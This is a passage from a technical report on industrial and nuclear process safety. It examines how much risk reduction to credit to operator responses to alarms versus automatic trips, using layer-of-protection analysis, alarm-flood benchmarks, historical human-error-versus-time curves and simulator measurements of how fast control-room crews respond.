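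|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges and colleagues | Control room only | More than 5 min | More than 10 min |
| Bridges and colleagues | Out in the plant | More than 10 min | More than 20 min |
| EEMUA 191, as cited by Akintoye and Harrow | Any safety alarm | At least 20 to 30 min | At least 20 to 30 min |

Meeting the minimum isn't sufficient. If the operator has less than 15 minutes to detect, diagnose and act, Bridges and colleagues don't accept expert judgement as support for a PFD of 0.1, and the site has to produce a calculation or drill results. They estimate the response time by adding up the time to notice the alarm, decide and act. They allow 5 minutes to decide for a clear alarm in a simple unit and 10 minutes in a complex one, and give no credit for diagnosing a novel fault. A limit just over 5 minutes therefore leaves almost no time to notice the alarm and turn the valve. By this method,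 the practical minimum must be a few minutes longer than the stated one, unless drills show that the crew is quicker.

They also report drills at three companies, in Malaysia, Canada and the US. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, then timed the response. In 98 tests across 12 alarms, the average response took 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, depending on the alarm. The limits were 10 to 30 minutes, and nobody failed.

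Taken together, 98 tests without a failure are fairly strong evidence that these operators failed less than about 3 per cent of the time once they had the card. The evidence for any single alarm is much weaker, because each was tested only 5 to 12 times, and an operator who fails one time in 10 would still pass five tests in a row 59 per cent of the time. The drills also left out detection, as Bridges and colleagues acknowledge. An operator who has just received a card knows that something is wrong and which alarm to deal with, but in a real upset, working out either of those might be the hard part.

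### Multiplying the layers

Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) is the standard way to combine these judgements. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the PFD of each independent protection layer. This gives an estimate of how often all the layers fail and the harm occurs, and the company compares that estimate with a target.

Take the chemical reactor that loses its cooling water. Suppose this happens 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The alarm and operator together have a PFD of 0.1, and the safety instrumented system has a PFD of 0.01. Then

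0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 harmful events a year,

or one in 10,000 years.

Suppose an engineer recalculates the process safety time and gets six minutes. Half of that, three minutes, is below the 5-minute minimum for a control room response, so the alarm loses its credit. The estimate rises tenfold, to 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year. To bring it back to 0.0001, the safety instrumented system needs a PFD of 0.001, one grade better than before.

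Instead of buying a better safety instrumented system, the designer could add a relief valve as another layer of protection, or gain time by using a less concentrated feed so that the reaction heats up more slowly. Lowering the alarm setting also gains time, but an alarm set closer to normal conditions will sound more often when nothing is wrong. Any of these may be better than relying on one system alone, and HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* tells inspectors to examine in detail any site where a safety instrumented system is the only means of reducing a risk.

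The method credits a control room response only above a time threshold. The response gets no credit if the process safety time is 9 minutes, but may be credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10 if it is 11 minutes. Two extra minutes presumably don't make operators that much more reliable. The nuclear rule has a similar threshold, but it is the same for every alarm.

Multiplying is also valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the automatic shutdown read the same temperature sensor, which sticks on 5 demands in 1,000. Then both layers fail together at least that often, and the harmful event happens at least 0.0005 times a year, five times the calculated figure. Separate sensors help, but at the Buncefield oil depot in the UK, a level alarm and an independent shutdown switch both failed before a tank overflowed.

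According to Primatech, IEC 61511 lets a company claim at most two protection layers from its basic control system, and only one if that system's failure started the event. These limits don't apply if the company designs and runs the system to the standard's own requirements. The layers must also be separate from each other. A backup controller of the same design doesn't count as separate, because one fault could stop both controllers.

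### When too many alarms arrive at once

An analyst who credits an alarm assumes that the operator will notice it and have time to respond. Neither is likely in an alarm flood. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) defines a flood as a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than 10 in 10 minutes, and counts it as over when the rate drops below 5 in 10 minutes. The publication collects benchmarks from IEC 62682, its American counterpart and EEMUA 191.

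| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in 10 minutes | About 1 | About 2 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | 20 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | Up to 2.5% | More than 2.5% |

According to the IChemE Safety Centre, the target is one alarm in 10 minutes because an operator needs, on average, about 10 minutes to evaluate the situation, correct it and see the reading start to recover before being ready for the next alarm. An alarm flood begins at 10 alarms in 10 minutes, which leaves the operator about one minute for each. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* says people may keep up with that rate, but only briefly and only if the alarms are simple.

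A low average alarm rate can hide alarm floods. Process Online's *Alarming discoveries* describes a petrochemical plant that averaged less than one alarm in 10 minutes over half a year, comfortably within the target. But it regularly had floods of about 20 alarms in 10 minutes, and sometimes more than 100. Floods also tend to happen when operators are needed most, because a disturbance in one part of a plant upsets others. Kemble points out that an automatic trip typically sets off a flood too. Floods have contributed to accidents, including the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery.

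Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands (2018) argue in *How Much Risk Can Safety Alarms Reduce?* that it may be wrong to credit the response to any alarm if an operator gets more than 12 alarms an hour on average or spends more than 5 per cent of the time in an alarm flood. They say the same of a plant that doesn't monitor its alarm system. Under this proposal, a site with a poorly kept alarm system would lose the credit for every hazard at once, and every risk estimate that included a tenfold reduction for an operator's response would become ten times higher. That seems right in principle, since an overloaded operator is a common cause of failure across all those alarms. An exception might be an alarm with its own separate display and an obvious response, such as an evacuation horn. Fialkowski and colleagues think a well-designed alarm of this kind could justify a hundredfold reduction.

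### What an automatic trip costs

If an operator can't respond in time, the obvious answer is an automatic trip. But spurious trips interrupt production, and a shutdown can itself create hazards. For example, a valve that closes suddenly may leave an upstream pump running against it, so designers often add secondary actions, such as stopping the pump, to deal with the trip's side effects.

After a spurious trip, operators have to restart the plant. Bridges and colleagues put the best achievable error rate for procedures such as starting up a process unit at about one mistake in 100 steps. In a restart with 100 manual steps, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 63 per cent if the mistakes are independent. Most mistakes will be harmless, but if one restart in 10,000 led to a serious accident and spurious trips happened once every two years, those trips would cause 0.00005 accidents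 a year, half as many as the reactor example allows from loss of cooling.

Designers use voting between sensors to reduce spurious trips. The invented figures below assume that sensors fail independently and that each one misses a real deviation on 1 demand in 100, raises a false signal once in 10 years, and is repaired within a day of a false signal.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real deviation | Spurious trips |
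|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | Once in 10 years |
| Two sensors, either can trip the plant | 0.0001 | Once in 5 years |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.02 | Once in about 18,000 years |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.0003 | Once in about 6,000 years |

With two sensors, the designer has to choose between missing fewer real deviations and having fewer false trips. Two-out-of-three voting improves both but requires a third sensor. A single sensor can then stick without disabling the trip, or give a false reading without causing a trip.

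Assuming that the sensors fail independently makes these numbers look better than they should. If 5 per cent of the missed deviations come from a cause that affects all three sensors at once, such as a calibration mistake that a technician repeats on each one, the two-out-of-three figure rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0008, and most of that comes from the shared cause. To guard against this, HSE recommends different technologies, physical separation and separate power supplies. Voting between sensors also doesn't protect against a shutdown valve that fails to close.

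A stuck valve is a hidden failure, because a valve that stays open in normal running looks healthy until something orders it to close. The first edition of IEC 61511, IEC (2003), notes that dangerous failures come to light through self-diagnosis, through a proof test, or when the system fails to act in a real emergency. A proof test is a deliberate check that the system still works. If dangerous failures occur at a rate λ and technicians test every *T* years, a failure stays hidden for half the interval on average, so

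PFD ≈ λ*T* / 2.

A valve that sticks once in 50 years has λ = 0.02 per year. With yearly tests its PFD is 0.01, which is the whole allowance in the original reactor example. With tests every five years it is 0.05. To reach the 0.001 required once the design no longer credits the alarm, technicians would have to test the valve ten times a year. If the plant keeps running and each test disables the valve for an hour, the tests alone leave the plant unprotected for about 0.0011 of the year, which already exceeds the target. The site would have to install a second valve or a much better one. Removing the operator from a calculation can therefore require substantial new equipment and maintenance.

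### Whether operators should stay in front of the trip

Bridges and colleagues think many companies are too reluctant to credit operator action. They point out that instruments also fail, and that a person can recognise a false alarm and prevent an unnecessary shutdown. Suppose a single sensor gives nine false readings for every real one. If it trips the plant directly, it causes nine unnecessary shutdowns, but if it alerts an operator who judges nine readings in ten correctly, about one of those nine still happens.

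But the same operator would ignore the real reading one time in ten. Fialkowski and colleagues also think that as the share of false alarms rises towards half, operators lose confidence in the alarm and their response falls towards zero. An alarm that stays on for a long time has a similar effect, because people come to regard it as normal. Spurious trips don't make a safety instrumented system any less likely to act on the next real demand. These claims are practitioners' judgement, offered without measurements, but they weaken the case for operators considerably. A person's ability to recognise false alarms would be worth most in a plant that has many of them, but people there are also the most likely to stop responding.

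Operators also need time to decide whether an alarm is real. An operator with an hour can compare other instruments or send someone to look, but with six minutes, checking may leave no time to act.

Most plants can use both the operator and an automatic trip. As in the reactor example, the alarm usually comes before the trip, so the trip still acts if the operator does nothing or wrongly decides that the alarm is false. HSE describes the usual purpose of alarms as helping operators reduce the number of demands on the safety systems. Recognising false alarms therefore helps keep the plant running, and an operator who misjudges one doesn't disable the last automatic defence.

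Using operators as a backup to the trip is much harder. Kemble discusses proposals for an alarm that sounds when a trip has failed, for instance because a valve hasn't closed. Feedback signals from the valves are often available already, and the alarm might prompt someone to shut the plant down another way. But by then the original event, the attempted trip and the wait to confirm its failure have used up much of the process safety time, and operators have to notice the new alarm among the many others that the trip set off. They might also come to treat silence as proof that the trip worked. If too little time remains for any realistic response, the alarm can't protect the process, although it may still start an evacuation sooner.

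## Models of human error against time, and the risk calculations built on them

A half-hour window, or a five-minute minimum for an alarm, is based on the view that people do badly when they have little time, but neither rule quantifies this. In the 1970s, analysts estimating the risk of reactor accidents needed a probability of failure for the crew, as they did for each pump and valve. They produced curves in which the human error probability (the estimated chance that a person or crew fails a given task under given conditions) falls as the minutes pass.

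### Estimates borrowed from aircrews and army recruits

An early curve of human error against time appears in NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975), part of a large study of US reactor risk known as WASH-1400. No plant had had a large pipe break, so the analysts had no record of how a crew behaves after one and drew on two studies of other emergencies. One collected incidents from US Air Force crews who survived engine failures, cabin fires and burst tyres. About 16 per cent of their critical actions made things worse or didn't help. In the other, researchers led army recruits to believe that mortar shells were falling closer and closer to their post. As many as a third of the new recruits fled instead of doing the task that would have stopped the shelling.

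From this the analysts took 0.2 to 0.3 as the average error rate under extreme stress, assuming that a pipe break would feel about as stressful. They called the range conservative, since a control room might be less frightening than a mortar attack. But the aircrew figure comes only from crews who survived, so it may well be too low.

They expected operators to disbelieve the instruments at first, do nothing for at least a minute, and probably do the wrong thing if they did act. They put the error rate at 0.9 five minutes after the break, 0.1 after 30 minutes and 0.01 after several hours, with a return to normal within seven days.

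In NRC's description, neither study measured how fast people recover, so the timing seems to be based on judgement. The analysts visited plants and asked operators to talk through an emergency. The operators could explain in general what to do, but weren't always sure where to find the switches needed if an automatic system failed, which was one reason for the high early error rates. For individual tasks, two specialists separately made estimates that always agreed to the nearest power of ten. This agreement is reassuring about consistency, but both specialists were working from much the same material.

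### The handbook's diagnosis curve

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia Laboratories expanded this work into a manual. Swain's *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1978) described the manual's contents as derived data, meaning generic error probabilities with ranges. Swain and Guttmann released a draft for comment, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, in 1980 and the final version in 1983.

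The 1983 curve gives the chance that a control room crew facing a single abnormal event has still not diagnosed it correctly by a given time after the alarms.

| Time | 1975 estimate: operator error after a large pipe break | 1983 handbook: crew has not diagnosed the event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 min | No useful action expected | 1.0 |
| 5 min | 0.9 | – |
| 10 min | About 0.5 (interpolated) | 0.1 |
| 20 min | – | 0.01 |
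| 30 min | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 60 min | – | 0.0001 |
| Several hours | 0.01 | – |

From 10 to 30 minutes, the handbook's figure drops tenfold every ten minutes. Measured human performance is rarely so regular, and the curve is based on expert judgement too. The handbook gives the 30-minute value an uncertainty factor of 10, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.01. Later analysts fitted curves to how long real crews took in simulators.

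Suppose 10,000 events each require an action within 10 minutes. Under the handbook's curve, the crew would fail to diagnose about 1,000 of them in time, or about 10 if the plant could wait 30 minutes. Automatic controls would fail once, at the rate of one failure per 10,000 demands that the NRC later assumed. Under the 1975 figures, a single operator would err about 5,000 times at 10 minutes and 1,000 times at 30.

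Both curves therefore strongly support automating an action that can't wait 10 minutes. At 30 minutes, the automatic controls would fail a thousandth as often as the operator of 1975, but only a tenth as often as the handbook's crew, assuming the controls are that reliable. A safety instrumented system with a PFD of 0.01, like the one in the chemical reactor example, would fail 100 times in 10,000 demands, which is more often than a crew with half an hour would fail by the handbook's curve.

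### From one operator to a crew

The two columns of the table differ partly because one describes a person and the other a crew. A worked example from NRC in 1975 shows how much that distinction matters. In it, someone has to open a particular pair of valves to switch to the sump when the water tank runs low, 20 to 30 minutes after a pipe break.

The analysts assumed that three people would be in the control room by then, each with a 0.1 chance of missing the need to act. If they err independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. A falling level on a meter should prompt somebody nine times in ten, which reduces the chance to 0.0001. An alarm then sounds with two minutes left, and the chance that all three ignore it is again 0.001. Multiplying 0.0001 by 0.001 gives a one in 10 million chance that nobody acts.

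The analysts didn't believe this number, because they distrusted any human error estimate below 0.00001, and they concluded only that inaction was unlikely. But three people under the same stress, looking at the same panel, are probably not independent. If they all follow one person's lead, the chance that all three miss the need to act stays at 0.1. Elsewhere in the study, the analysts handled loosely linked errors by taking the geometric mean of the values for full dependence and independence. Here that would give √(0.1 × 0.001) = 0.01, ten times the 0.001 they used for the three operators.

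The error that mattered more was choosing the wrong switches. The analysts put this at 0.01, because one person would probably work the valves with nobody checking. In three cases out of four the mistaken choice would be the neighbouring pair, which has similar numbers and labels. The operator needs that pair in the next step, and would notice nine times in ten that something was wrong. So

0.01 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.00075,

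which the analysts rounded to 0.001. (This counts only the neighbouring pair. The other quarter of wrong choices would add up to 0.0025 if nobody noticed them.) More time might help the operator notice the mistake, but clearer labels would attack it directly.

### Issue B-17: would more automation be worth the money?

In March 1982 the NRC used error rates of this kind to evaluate issue B-17, the proposal to set time criteria for operator actions and automate any action that didn't meet them. It measured the benefit in man-rem, the sum of radiation doses across a population, so 100 people receiving one rem each make 100 man-rem.

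The NRC started from a total risk of 280,000 man-rem from all the plants over their remaining lives. It assumed that operator error caused 40 per cent of this, or 112,000 man-rem, and divided that share equally between the short-term response to an accident and the long-term recovery. It also assumed the following.

| | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from operator error | 56,000 man-rem | 56,000 man-rem |
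| Share of response actions that operators take | 10% | 50% |
| Share of those actions that new rules would automate | 50% | 20% |
| Operator failure rate per demand | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Automatic control failure rate per demand | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Replacing a failure rate of 0.01 with 0.0001 removes 99 per cent of the failures, and replacing 0.001 removes 90 per cent. The NRC printed its assumptions and results without the steps between, but this multiplication reproduces them:

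short term: 56,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.99 ≈ 2,800 man-rem

long term: 56,000 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.90 ≈ 5,000 man-rem

The total is 7,800 man-rem averted. The cost was $72 million: $14.3 million for design work at 143 plants, $53.7 million for equipment and installation, and $4 million for the agency. The NRC expected no extra maintenance costs, because the manual controls had also needed maintenance, and it listed no cost for spurious trips. Dividing the benefit by the cost gives about 108 man-rem per million dollars, and the NRC gave the issue a medium priority on that basis.

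Nearly two-thirds of the benefit comes from the long term, when the NRC assumed that operators were ten times more reliable. Designers had already automated most of the early actions, which left less to gain there. The result also hardly depends on how often stressed operators fail, because the 40 per cent figure had already fixed the total risk from operators. Raising their failure rate from 0.01 to 0.1, the 1975 value at 30 minutes, changes the factor only from 0.99 to 0.999.

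The 40 per cent figure matters much more. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for NRC staff, cite a 1985 study that put the human share of nuclear plant risk at 50 to 70 per cent. At 60 per cent, the benefit would be 11,700 man-rem.

The shares of actions in the second row of the table are harder to justify. The 56,000 man-rem is already the risk from operators alone, so automating half of their actions should remove about half of it. Multiplying by 10 per cent first seems to discount the same thing twice. Without the second row, the benefit would be about 38,000 man-rem, nearly five times as large. The discount might make sense if most of the operators' risk came from mistakes that automation wouldn't prevent, such as switching off a pump that the core needs, but the NRC didn't give that reason.

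The NRC warned that a design-specific analysis could raise or lower the score by one to two orders of magnitude. At two orders of magnitude, spending a million dollars could avert anything from about 1 man-rem to about 10,000, so the calculation is too imprecise to show whether automating these actions was worthwhile.

The agency recommended a more rigorous calculation once it had actual criteria to evaluate. Of the improvements the staff cited when they closed the issue in 2000, the emergency procedures organised by symptom are the most relevant to the diagnosis curve. They let a crew respond to falling pressure or water level before it has worked out which accident is happening, so a late diagnosis may do less harm.

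### Time is only one influence on error

The 1975 curve falls because, as NRC acknowledged, the analysts assumed that the plant comes under control as people and machines respond. They made an exception for operators who act under severe time pressure and see their action fail. One theory they cited holds that the error rate then doubles with each failed attempt. An operator who starts at an error rate of 0.2 would go to 0.4, then 0.8, and be completely disorganised by the third further attempt. In such an accident, the crew could be less reliable at minute 25 than at minute 5.

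Other factors can matter more than the time available. Kelly and Boring list the kinds of human error that 40 NRC inspection teams identified after plant events. Management and organisation came up in 83 per cent of the inspections, procedures in 65 per cent and workload in only 10 per cent. These events weren't all emergencies, so the figures don't show what goes wrong in the first minutes, but they suggest that a crew with poor procedures could waste extra time.

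Modellers can fairly reply that they never used time alone. The 1975 analysts adjusted their error rates for confusing labels, poor written instructions, lack of practice and whether an alarm or only a meter would reveal a mistake. They also needed the rates to be accurate only to within about a factor of ten. They thought breaking a task into small steps made them less likely to overlook an important way to fail and made disagreements between analysts easier to trace.

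Newer methods continue in this direction. The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method calculates the error probability from the ways thinking can fail and the conditions that make those failures more likely. A related NRC method models uncertainty about time and is intended partly to reduce differences between analysts, which suggests that those differences had been a problem.

Gore, Dukelow and colleagues compared a simplified descendant of the handbook's method with results from simulator examinations, in which operators failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or about 1 per cent. That is close to the 0.01 in issue B-17, but it is a limited check on the older numbers because the part of the method they assessed covers actions after the diagnosis, and people sitting an examination expect an emergency.

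### Automatic systems fail together too

Multiplying the failure rates of duplicate parts easily gives the rate of 0.0001 for automatic controls, but this method can mislead, as the 1975 study shows. A diesel generator failed to start about 3 times in 100, so two should both fail about once in 1,000 demands. However, when the outside supply fails, both generators must take up the whole emergency load at once, and the sudden load could trip both. The study judged this ten times as likely, at 0.01, based on what it called sparse data.

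NRC also estimated how often a technician would repeat a calibration mistake, the shared cause that weakens voting between sensors. In its example, a technician calibrates three amplifiers in the reactor protection system and has a 0.01 chance of setting the first one wrongly. If the errors were independent, all three would be wrong once in a million times. But NRC put the chance of repeating the error on the second amplifier at 0.1, and treated a third error as certain after two. All three would then be wrong once in 1,000 times, before counting later checks that would probably catch the mistake. Automating an action therefore shifts some of the human error from control room operators to technicians in the workshop, where there is usually more time to find it.

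The benefit estimated in Issue B-17 is much more sensitive to shared causes of failure in the automatic controls than to the error rate of stressed operators. If shared causes raised the controls' failure rate from 0.0001 to 0.001, the controls would be no more reliable than operators in the long term, and the long-term benefit would disappear. The short-term benefit would fall to about 2,500 man-rem, roughly a third of the original total.

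Analysts of the time looked for shared causes of failure and found that these had a very significant effect on the overall risk. Shared causes made little difference in many individual systems, though, because a single human error or broken part could already disable the system.

### What automation leaves for people to do

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a different objection in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator watches a system that almost always works, and has to take over when it doesn't, probably in a situation the designer didn't foresee. Skills fade without use, and people are poor at watching for rare events. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

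The 1975 estimates support some of this. The analysts gave passive inspection an error rate of 0.5, reasoning that people perform badly when a task is too dull as well as when it is too stressful. The operators who hesitated over where switches were located were describing the manual backup to an automatic system, which is the kind of task Bainbridge had in mind.

She also observed that operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring an automatic system may need something similar in an emergency. Her criticism of automation therefore also supports a long no-credit window.

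The B-17 calculation does not account for her objection, because it assumes that operators perform the remaining manual actions as well as before. In the short term, half of their actions would become automatic. If lack of practice doubled the error rate on the other half, the whole benefit would disappear. In the long term, operators would keep 80 per cent of their actions, and an increase of about a quarter in the error rate would cancel the benefit.

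A modeller could respond by giving the remaining actions a higher error probability, but would need data to decide how much higher. The loss of practice may also be small for emergency actions, because operators hardly ever perform them in normal running, even in plants that aren't automated. They practise them in simulators, and a plant can continue that training after it automates. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person to step in, might need the greatest investment in operator training.

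## Simulator measurements of how fast control-room crews respond

The error curves of the 1970s and 1980s relied heavily on expert judgement, because almost nobody had timed a control room crew in an emergency. In March 1980 Oak Ridge National Laboratory began a programme to collect such timings for the NRC. The engineering firm General Physics timed crews in training simulators, and researchers at Memphis State University looked for similar events in the records of working plants. The programme's immediate purpose was to check the time limits in the draft American standard for operator actions.

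### Ten malfunctions and 24 crews

Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, tested 24 crews on ten malfunctions in a boiling water reactor simulator. The crews, mostly of four people, came from three utilities for refresher training and didn't know which malfunction was coming. The simulator's computer recorded every alarm and switch. For most events, response time ran from the alarm until anyone in the crew took the first significant action that the procedures called for.

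The median in the table is the time by which half the crews had acted. The 95th percentile, estimated from a curve fitted to the measurements, is the time by which 19 crews in 20 would act. The last column gives the minimum time the draft standard required before a designer could count on a first manual action.

| Malfunction | Median | 95th percentile | Draft standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged fuel | 7 s | 22 s | 1,200 s |
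| Loss of cooling during shutdown | 7 s | 56 s | 300 s |
| Feedwater pump failure | 10 s | 54 s | 300 s |
| Feedwater control failure | 12 s | 69 s | 300 s |
| Loss of off-site power | 12 s | 54 s | 600 s |
| Turbine trip | 17 s | 54 s | 300 s |
| Leak in a condenser tube | 75 s | 321 s | 300 s |
| Relief valve stuck open | 89 s | 349 s | 600 s |
| Radioactivity in a cooling circuit | 112 s | 297 s | 300 s |
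| Loss of condenser vacuum | 185 s | 386 s | 300 s |

The slowest of more than 200 timed responses took 385 seconds, just under six and a half minutes. If time to first action is the right measure, these crews needed far less than 30 minutes.

The measurements don't show how long crews took to diagnose the malfunction. Observers were supposed to note when each crew recognised it, but they gave up because they couldn't follow four people at once. Operators had memorised the first steps for many alarms, and Beare and colleagues point out that operators often act before they fully understand an event, then use the plant's reaction to help work it out. A quick first action may also not be enough. When the feedwater control failed, eight crews didn't control the water level in time to prevent an automatic trip.

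In the slow events, the crew had to search for the faulty equipment. When a relief valve stuck open, someone had to leave the main panels and read a temperature recorder on a back panel to find out which valve it was. When a condenser leaked, the crew had to check several instruments to find the affected condenser. Damaged fuel was the most serious event in the set but got the fastest response, because the alarms were specific and the crew knew what to do after the resulting trip.

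The American standard allows more time for rarer and more severe events, but Beare and colleagues did not find that crews took longer to respond to them, and called the standard's fixed times arbitrary. The diagnosis times in the 1994 edition were already in the 1981 draft, so they can't have come from the 1984 simulator measurements that Lee and colleagues credited. Measurements may have been a reason to keep the numbers, but the American times have less empirical support than they first appear to. The simulator results don't refute the standard either, since it allows more time partly because severe events are more stressful, and a simulation probably doesn't reproduce that stress.

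### Why the slow crews should set the window

The median crew acts on the condenser leak in 75 seconds. If a designer relied on crews to act within that time, half of them would be too late.

To describe the other half, Beare and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. It rises steeply at short times and has a long tail of slow ones. Only two numbers are needed, the median *M* and a spread σ:

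chance that a crew has not acted by time *t* = 1 − Φ(ln(*t*/*M*)/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. For the condenser leak, the two percentiles in the table imply that *M* is 75 seconds and σ is about 0.89. The formula then gives:

| Time the plant can wait | Crews that have not acted |
|---|---|
| 75 s | 50% |
| 150 s | 22% |
| 300 s | 6% |
| 600 s | 1% |

The draft standard's five minutes would therefore be too short for about 6 crews in 100. The safety instrumented system in the chemical reactor example fails on 1 demand in 100. To get the same reliability from the crew, the designer would have to allow about ten minutes, eight times the median, just for the crew to start acting.

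The slowest of the 21 crews that faced the condenser leak took 299 seconds. But if 1 crew in 20 is very slow, a sample of 21 has about a 34 per cent chance of including none of them. A designer who takes the slowest observed time as the limit could easily miss these very slow crews, so it is hard to avoid fitting some kind of curve. The curve can also mislead, because 21 measurements are too few to check its estimate that the chance of no action after 30 minutes is about 2 in 10,000.

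Crews that were slow in one exercise were only slightly more likely to be slow in the next. The crew that took 299 seconds to respond to the condenser leak responded to the loss of shutdown cooling in one second, which tied for the fastest time. The tail of slow responses seems to come mostly from ordinary crews that are occasionally slow, so retraining the slow crews would probably not remove it.

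### Skipped steps

The draft standard dealt only with time, so Beare and colleagues also counted how often crews failed to operate a switch when their procedures required it in all circumstances. The crews missed 33 of 614 operations, or 5.4 per cent. That is about 18 times the general rate for skipping an item in a procedure given in the 1980 draft of Swain and Guttmann's handbook, which was about 0.3 per cent.

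Part of that gap comes from how the researchers counted omissions. Skipping one step that involved four switches counted as four omissions, and some of the skipped operations were housekeeping with little effect on the plant. The handbook's rate also covers all kinds of tasks, most of them done in calmer conditions than an emergency. Gore and colleagues reported a failure rate of about 1 per cent for critical tasks, which may be a better guide to the errors that matter.

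Beare and colleagues did not count wrong actions, because they had no practical way to list everything an operator might do wrongly. Their error rate therefore does not measure how often hasty crews switch off something the reactor needs.

Faster crews didn't skip more steps than slower ones, and five of the six fastest skipped none. But crews tended to skip more steps in the events they responded to fastest, perhaps because they worked from memory in those events and had time to open the procedures in the others. This explanation is tentative because there were only eight events to compare. If it's right, a longer window helps partly by giving crews time to read the procedures.

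### Models built on the timings

*Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, 1984), the last report of the Oak Ridge programme, turned the measurements into a computer model. The model divides the crew's work into detecting a disturbance, processing the information, operating equipment and recovering from errors. An analyst describes the task and the conditions, and the model produces a range of times for completing the action correctly, with a probability for each. Designers need these completion times more than the time of the crew's first action. But the model represents the plant only as a fixed delay before a safety limit is exceeded, so the crew's early actions can't change how much time is left.

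Other analysts used the human cognitive reliability (HCR) model, which predicts how likely a crew is not to have responded by a given time. *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) tested it against timings from a full-scale simulator. The paper supported the basic framework but criticised some parts of the model and found that the technique relied on the analyst's judgement. Even when curves are fitted to real timings, someone still has to decide which curve suits a new event. Beare and colleagues also thought it would be difficult to predict response times for a task nobody had yet timed, because the times depended so much on the particular task. Tasks in a new design have usually not been timed.

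The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the US power industry, sponsored another set of simulator measurements, the Operator Reliability Experiments. *Advances in human reliability analysis methodology part II* describes how the researchers combined the times of malfunctions, alarms and actions with plant readings such as temperature and pressure, observers' notes on how accurate and complete the actions were, and discussions with the crews afterwards. This method could distinguish a crew that acted quickly from one that acted correctly, but it took so much labour that the developers automated it. Moieni, Spurgin and Spurgin (1992), in *Use of simulator data on operator response times*, re-evaluated the experiments to support the revision of the American standard, for both pressurised and boiling water reactors.

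A tougher test of a model is to have analysts predict how crews will perform without knowing what the crews did. In the International Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Empirical Study, licensed crews worked through accidents on a research simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, and separate teams of analysts made predictions this way. Nine teams of analysts took part in a follow-up study with US crews, and several methods had two teams each. This arrangement is relevant to the weakness in the HCR model because if two teams use the same method and disagree about the same action, the difference must come from the analysts.

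### Harder accidents and larger databases

Most of the Oak Ridge malfunctions had one cause and a familiar remedy. The researchers chose them partly because they could identify the right actions in advance and the exercises had training value. These are sensible reasons, but they exclude accidents in which the right action is unclear.

In a later set of trials for the NRC, up to 11 crews from each of two US plants faced two kinds of harder emergency, a leak of reactor coolant into a connected low-pressure system and a loss of the plant's means of removing heat. The researchers analysed 38 runs and found several cases in which the procedures didn't fully cover the situation. The crews coped by working out for themselves what was happening and planning a response. This is a good argument for having people in the control room, and also a reason to distrust response times from simpler events,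 where a memorised first step was often enough.

More recent work has produced more data but has not necessarily solved the problem of the slow tail. The NRC now collects data on crew performance from routine simulator training. One data set holds 25,784 crew performances, but they are spread over 2,014 training objectives, an average of about 13 for each. One experiment in a fully digital control room varied the operators' experience, the urgency and the complexity of the task, with four crews. If 1 crew in 20 is very slow, there is only about a 19 per cent chance that a sample of four would include one. Such an experiment can help explain what slows a typical crew, but it can't provide a 95th percentile for response times.

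### What happens outside the simulator

Crews in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong. In the feedwater control exercise, eight crews acted before the alarm sounded, about eight seconds after the fault began. Beare and colleagues attributed this to operators expecting something to happen at any minute. The crews were also larger than the two or three people who normally ran a reactor of this kind, which made it more likely that someone would spot the problem quickly. They also had less reason to hesitate, because they were in no danger and did not risk shutting down a real plant over a false alarm.

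The Oak Ridge researchers knew this from the start, so they wanted plant records as well. Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky found in *Response times of nuclear power plant operations* (1982) that experienced operators were generally slower in real plants than in the simulator, and that their times varied more. Operators in the plants took much longer to respond to gradual events than to sudden ones, with a much wider range of times, but this difference didn't appear in the simulator. Across all the events, the 95th percentile response time averaged five times the median.

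Krois and Haas (1985), in *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data*, found that experienced boiling water reactor operators responded six to seven times faster in the simulator than in plant records. If that factor applies to the 95th percentiles in the first table, the six events with quick responses would take at most about 8 minutes, and the other four would take about 30 to 45 minutes. The same half hour would then be more than enough for the first group but too short for the second.

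There are good reasons not to take that calculation literally. Krois and Haas called the comparison suggestive and far from conclusive. Operators often wrote up the plant logs some time after the event and rounded to the nearest minute, which is a large error for an action that takes ten seconds. The gap was also absent among less experienced operators in the programme's pressurised water reactor exercises, which eventually covered 34 crews and 21 events. Those operators took at least as long in the simulator as in the field. A later analysis used records from the plant that the simulator copied and found the times more comparable.

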